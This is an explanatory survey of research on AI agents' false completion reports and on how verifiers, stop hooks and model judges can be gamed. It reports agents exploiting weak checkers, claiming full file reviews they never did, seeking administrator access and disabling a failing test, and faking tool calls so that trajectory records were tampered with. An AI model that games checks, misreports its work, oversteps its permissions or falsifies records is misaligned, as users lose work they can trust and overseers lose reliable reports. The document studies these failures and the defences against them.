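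A model trained on a checker's verdicts learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, which may not be correct work. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the checker checks only the last pair. A model that gets only that pair right gets the same reward as one that gets the whole answer right. With four possible pairs, a random guess passes the checker one time in four but is fully correct only one time in 4,096.

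The same thing happened with a much more rigorous checker. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs that software could prove correct against a formal specification. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the specifications were weak, and the models had learned to exploit them instead of implementing the intended solution. A developer who looked only at the reward would have missed this.

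Luo and colleagues use the evaluator to decide which runs to keep, so the agent is not rewarded for passing its own checks. They also tell the teacher not to alter supplied tests or weaken the requirements. A run that exploited a loophole in a faulty evaluator could still enter the training data.

Tao and colleagues hide and freeze the test, give no reward to an agent that edits tests, and give a much smaller reward for passing one test than for passing the full set. Still, training the Repair agent with generated tests instead of the developers' tests lowered its final result from 72.6% to 70.9%. They also warn that Test and Repair agents trained together might adapt to each other instead of the task. For example, the Test agent could learn to write tests that the Repair agent's patches usually pass.

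The risk is greater for DeepSeekMath-V2 because the verifier judges both the proof and the prover's self-assessment. If the verifier consistently overlooks some kind of gap, a prover that leaves such a gap and gives itself full marks earns the maximum reward, because the proof looks complete and the self-assessment looks honest. The prover also starts as a copy of the verifier, so the two may well overlook the same gaps.

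DeepSeek responded by improving the verifier as the prover improved. For each new proof, the system generated many separate analyses and ran further checks to confirm any faults they reported. It labelled the proof flawed if these checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, and correct if no analysis found a genuine fault. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but a flawed proof would have entered the training data as correct if every analysis missed the flaw.

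## How the results of checks reach the final report

An agent can run a valid check, get a correct result and still send the user a false report, because nothing in the basic agent loop compares the report with the result. Suppose the billing agent runs all the company's tests after changing the date function, and three tests for printed invoices fail. If it reports "The date fix is in, and its tests pass", that statement may be true, but the developer won't learn about the three failures.

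### Genuine checks beside false claims

Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports by coding agents with the records of the work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports, and two or more in 100 reports. An unfaithful claim is one that the record contradicts or doesn't support. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the share may be different elsewhere.

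Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded. Agents had misreported the outcome of a check in only 21 of these claims, and what they had done or when in 13. In 235, they had overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production. The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version, and the new one hadn't started yet. The collection includes only claims that a user questioned, so it would miss an invented check that everybody believed.

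Some agents report that their code works without having run the final version. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. All nine unsupported reports in this part of the benchmark claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users can trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success.

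Running the tests doesn't prevent these errors. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment with four coding agents. Two of them, Claude Code and Codex, ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps for which the researcher could read the tool calls. The experiment as a whole still produced 13 confirmed false successes. In one, the agent began its message by stating that both functions were implemented, and only then mentioned that its tests were failing because a package was missing. A developer who read only the first line would have missed the failure.

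An agent can also reach the right verdict but misdescribe the evidence for it. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, had two models interpret the results of 16 software checks, sometimes with the records missing. All 122 verdicts the models delivered were correct, but only 95 of the 128 responses described the facts accurately and claimed no more than the evidence supported.

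### What agents claimed to have read in OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure overclaims about one simple action, reading files. Each of its five review tasks ends with a short brief for the user. The agent must audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments program is ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents. The researchers asked the agents to state what their review had covered. They didn't break any tools or hide any files, and each set of files was small enough for every proprietary model tested to read in full.

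For each file, a program finds the lines that appear in no other file in the task. It counts the file as touched if at least one of those lines appears in the output of a tool call by the main agent or a helper, so listing the file's name isn't enough.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. A language model compared the report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files and judged 80.4% of the reports misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't disclose that the review was incomplete (27.5%).

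| Model | Runs with an untouched file | Gap admitted | Gap left out | Full review falsely claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
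| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini, which had 40. Agents made 775 claims of a full review. Even if every agent that touched all the files made one, 409 of those claims, or 53%, would be false.

Some of the claims were far from true. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all "in full". Claude Opus 5 missed 46 of the 221 files in the payments program and told the user it had read every one, "not a sample". But in one of its proof reviews, Opus 5 said it had read 74 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its report. A user could act on that report because it shows where to look next.

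Each task also contained one to four planted defects, such as a disabled fraud alarm. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't, so the misses come mainly from unread lines, not from the claim itself. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), but their users knew that the review was incomplete. The rate was higher partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find.

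Reading a file doesn't guarantee an accurate report on it either. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual approval. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change, and approved the proof. It also reported that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step lacked one. They suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page.

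### A lenient measure and a model judge

The benchmark counts a file as read if the agent has seen a single line of it, so a stricter measure would find more false claims. Of the runs in which agents saw at least part of every file, 17.8% covered less than half the lines. In another run that counted as a complete review, GPT-5.6 Sol said it had read all 240 proofs but had seen only 57% of the lines.

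The reports that left out a gap are harder to classify. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and then listed the areas it had inspected. Every number in that statement was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of the files. Some readers would call this misleading, while others would call it an ordinary description of a selective review. The 52.8% that explicitly claimed a full review are therefore stronger evidence of false reporting than the 80.4% total.

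The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the agent's report and the lists of touched and untouched files, but not the trajectory. It judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were over whether an agent had claimed a full review or only failed to mention the gap, which wouldn't affect the total. The judge was therefore consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

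The choice of tasks also limits what a developer can conclude from the rates. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce overclaims, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Agents would probably leave fewer files unread in an ordinary small job.

### Claims passed on from subagents

Many agents can start other agents, called subagents, which do part of the work and send back an account of it. The main agent may see only that account. If a subagent skips ten of 50 files but claims to have read them all, the main agent can repeat the false claim without having any evidence against it in its own messages. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

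To see how delegation affects reports, the researchers ran six Claude and GPT models on all five tasks, either requiring or forbidding subagents, with 600 runs per condition.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with an untouched file | 342 | 195 |
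| Misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
| Reports that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Requiring agents to use subagents clearly improved the work and lowered the share of all runs with a misleading report from 46% to about 31%. But agents that still missed a file were less likely to admit it, and the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. That share was already close to 100% for the GPT models, so the increase came mainly from the Claude models. For Claude Fable 5, for example, it rose from 64.9% to 100%.

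One possible explanation is that the main agents didn't know what their subagents had skipped. Delegation had also removed many of the gaps, so the runs that remained incomplete may have been different. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

In one of the better runs, Fable 5 used six subagents to read the payments program, then checked every serious finding against the source code before reporting it. This check protects the user from invented defects, but it can't reveal a defect that a subagent failed to mention. To find such omissions, the main agent needs a list of the files each subagent opened, which the scaffold can compile from the tool calls.

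### Developers' own tests of honest reporting

AI companies also test how their models report on work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document it published with the model, includes a test of "code summary honesty". The details here are second-hand, from a commentary on the later Fable 5 card (Digital Applied, 2026). The model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

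Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes three tests of the work a model does before it reports. In the first, the model uses existing code to analyse a dataset. Either the data has a planted flaw or the code mishandles the data, for example by replacing broken measurements with zero. Opus 5 pointed out the problem every time, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

The second test measures overconfidence. A teammate gives the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar tool and asks for something similar. The model should read the tool's documentation before running anything that could change the system. Opus 5 scored near the maximum.

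In the third, the model investigates why a computing job is failing, and a careless reading of the evidence would lead it to take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion on every problem. However, the right answer was always to leave the machine alone, so a merely hesitant model would also do well. Anthropic says this is why the older Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5.

The card also includes a score for "false completion claims", based on about 3,200 simulated investigations per model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 misled users about as often as its other recent models, or less often, and was much better at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour. The scores are averages on a severity scale, so they don't show what share of completion reports were false. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours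 found in coding work.

Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time in Anthropic's test, but falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. Both results can be right, because some failures are easier to notice than others. In Anthropic's summary test, the failure is visible because the session contains failing tests. In OverclaimBench, an unread file produces no error message. To disclose it, the agent has to compare the list of files with the ones it opened, at the end of a long job and without being prompted.

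The tests also serve different purposes. Smyth and colleagues adjusted their tasks until overclaims appeared. Anthropic tracks the same behaviours from one model to the next, and may well have trained its models to avoid them. A test on which several models get full marks can't show which problems remain. A developer can reasonably expect Fable 5 to mention a failing test, but shouldn't assume it has read everything it says it has.

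### Reports that carry their evidence

One remedy is for the agent to attach evidence to its claim. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming success name the version of the work it checked, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim, and anything still unverified. In the billing job, the agent could attach the query that listed the corrected charges, the rows it returned, and the name of the database. The developer would then see at once if the agent had queried the test copy.

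The scaffold should copy these details directly from the tool output, because an agent that types them out can change or omit some. This ensures that the check ran and gave the quoted result, but not that it was a good check. For example, the billing agent's flawed test, which expects a charge on 28 March, would still produce genuine evidence. The developer also has to understand the output. Many readers would take the line "No fixes applied" to mean that the code was clean, as one agent did.

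Yang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested how such reports affect the decisions of the people who read them. They did test FaithDetector, a tool built with GPT-6 Astra that checks a report before delivery by comparing its claims one by one with the trajectory. On 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

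These results are far better than those of Advani's judges, who could hardly tell false successes from real ones. The main reason is probably that the tasks were different. Yang and colleagues decided whether a claim was faithful by reading the records, and the detector had access to the same records. Advani's judges had to guess the contents of a database they couldn't see. FaithDetector would have the same difficulty with a sincere report based on a misleading tool message.

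A detector can also be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that installing a package had created a certain file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterward, although the installation normally creates it. If developers penalized every unsupported claim, agents might learn to leave out real achievements. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring overstated, accurate and overly cautious versions of the same report, and giving the accurate version the highest score.

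### Scripts that block stopping

A stop hook blocks the agent from finishing until a check passes, but its reliability depends on its script. If the script accepts any earlier pass, the agent can edit the code after testing it and still finish. A script that blocks only when a test fails may also let the agent finish when the tests never started. In one of Gao's runs, the agent's own edit crashed the test program before either requested test ran. Both results came back as "unknown", and the agent still claimed that it had fixed the bug.

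Gao's standard for a supported completion avoids both problems. The agent must have changed something, and its latest result for each required test must be a pass on the exact final version of the code. The tests must also pass when the researcher reruns them after the agent stops.

A patch can meet even this standard without working. In one Django task, a program printed "Working...", called a flush command to make the text appear immediately, and later printed "OK", but the flush command had no effect. Qwen3-Coder left the command broken and added an automatic flush to every print instead. The project's test checked only that a flush had happened at some point, so the patch passed and met all of Gao's conditions.

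Gao then cleared the test's record after the first print and called the flush command by itself, and nothing happened. The patch also broke previously working programs whose output has no flush function. A different model fixed the bug properly, and its patch had the same results on the original test, so a script that reads only those results can't distinguish the two patches.

The best evidence that required tests reduce false reports is Deng's experiment with Autopilot, but Autopilot could also stop and report that it was stuck. An agent that can finish only by passing a check has an incentive to get around the check when the task is impossible.

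Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested how agents behave when something outside their control blocks the work. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in files that it had no permission to change. It had enough evidence of this by its fifth step, but it went on to seek administrator access and disable the failing test, and stopped only when its 80 steps ran out. Across eight models, about a third of the runs that needed outside help used up all their steps, although the agent had nearly always seen enough to know that it was stuck.

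The agents could already end a run by marking the work as unverified. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The benefit depended on the model, since Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. Agents almost always named the obstacle when they handed over a problem, but 35.7% of the handovers only partly described what the agent had done and whether it had verified the work. So being able to hand over a problem makes it easier for an agent to admit failure, but the scaffold still has to supply the facts about testing.

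### A separate judge of the stopping condition

The scaffold can have another model, rather than a fixed script, decide whether the agent has met the condition for stopping. This suits conditions that are hard to express in a program, such as "the report describes its own coverage accurately". OverclaimBench already contains most of what such a check would need. A program lists the files the agent hasn't opened, and a model compares the list with the report. A scaffold that did this before delivering the report could send Opus 5 back with the names of the 46 files it hadn't opened.

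Smyth and colleagues used their judge only to score finished runs, so they don't report whether agents would respond to its verdicts by reading the files, correcting the claim or making it vaguer. The experiments with final checks described earlier suggest that a separate judge would catch some false reports and block some good work.

A judge can rely on the trajectory only if the agent can't alter it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Smyth and colleagues report that agents that expected a scorer to inspect their trajectories had tried ways to tamper with the records. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 trajectories. A scaffold should therefore record the tool calls somewhere the agent can't write to, and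 give the judge that copy.

### Training a model to confess

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI found that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, then trained it to admit failure by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Nobody has published results for the same models without this training, so the figure doesn't prove that the training failed. But admitting that a task is impossible may be a different skill from admitting that a tedious part of a possible task was skipped.

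OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different method, in which the model receives a request for a confession after it has given its answer. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower that reward.

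*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this should work even if the model can fool the judge. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it, but a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward on average. If a false denial in the model's confession would also fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

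In one experiment, OpenAI asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, and deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence, whatever its real length. The first sentence of the published example has 11 words, and the model wrote in its confession that the sentence didn't appear to have 12. During training, the judge became less accurate about the letters as the model learned to fool it, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all its failures, even though the same weak judge scored the confessions.

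OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess is higher, because it didn't break an instruction in every case. If it had broken instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

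In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction, while the untrained model often said it was unsure. The main exception was a test in which the model gave wrong answers on purpose. It often admitted the answers were wrong but didn't explain why it had given them.

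Confessions could suit the overclaims that OverclaimBench measures, because the agent's own trajectory shows which files it skipped. But OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept, and its published tests don't cover long file reviews or completion reports. A model that confesses also keeps any reward it earned by cheating. The confession leaves the original report unchanged, so somebody has to show the confession to the user or use it to correct the report.

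OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from real confusion, when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. For example, the agent that sent the clerk the wrong quarter's invoices couldn't confess the mistake because it hadn't noticed it.
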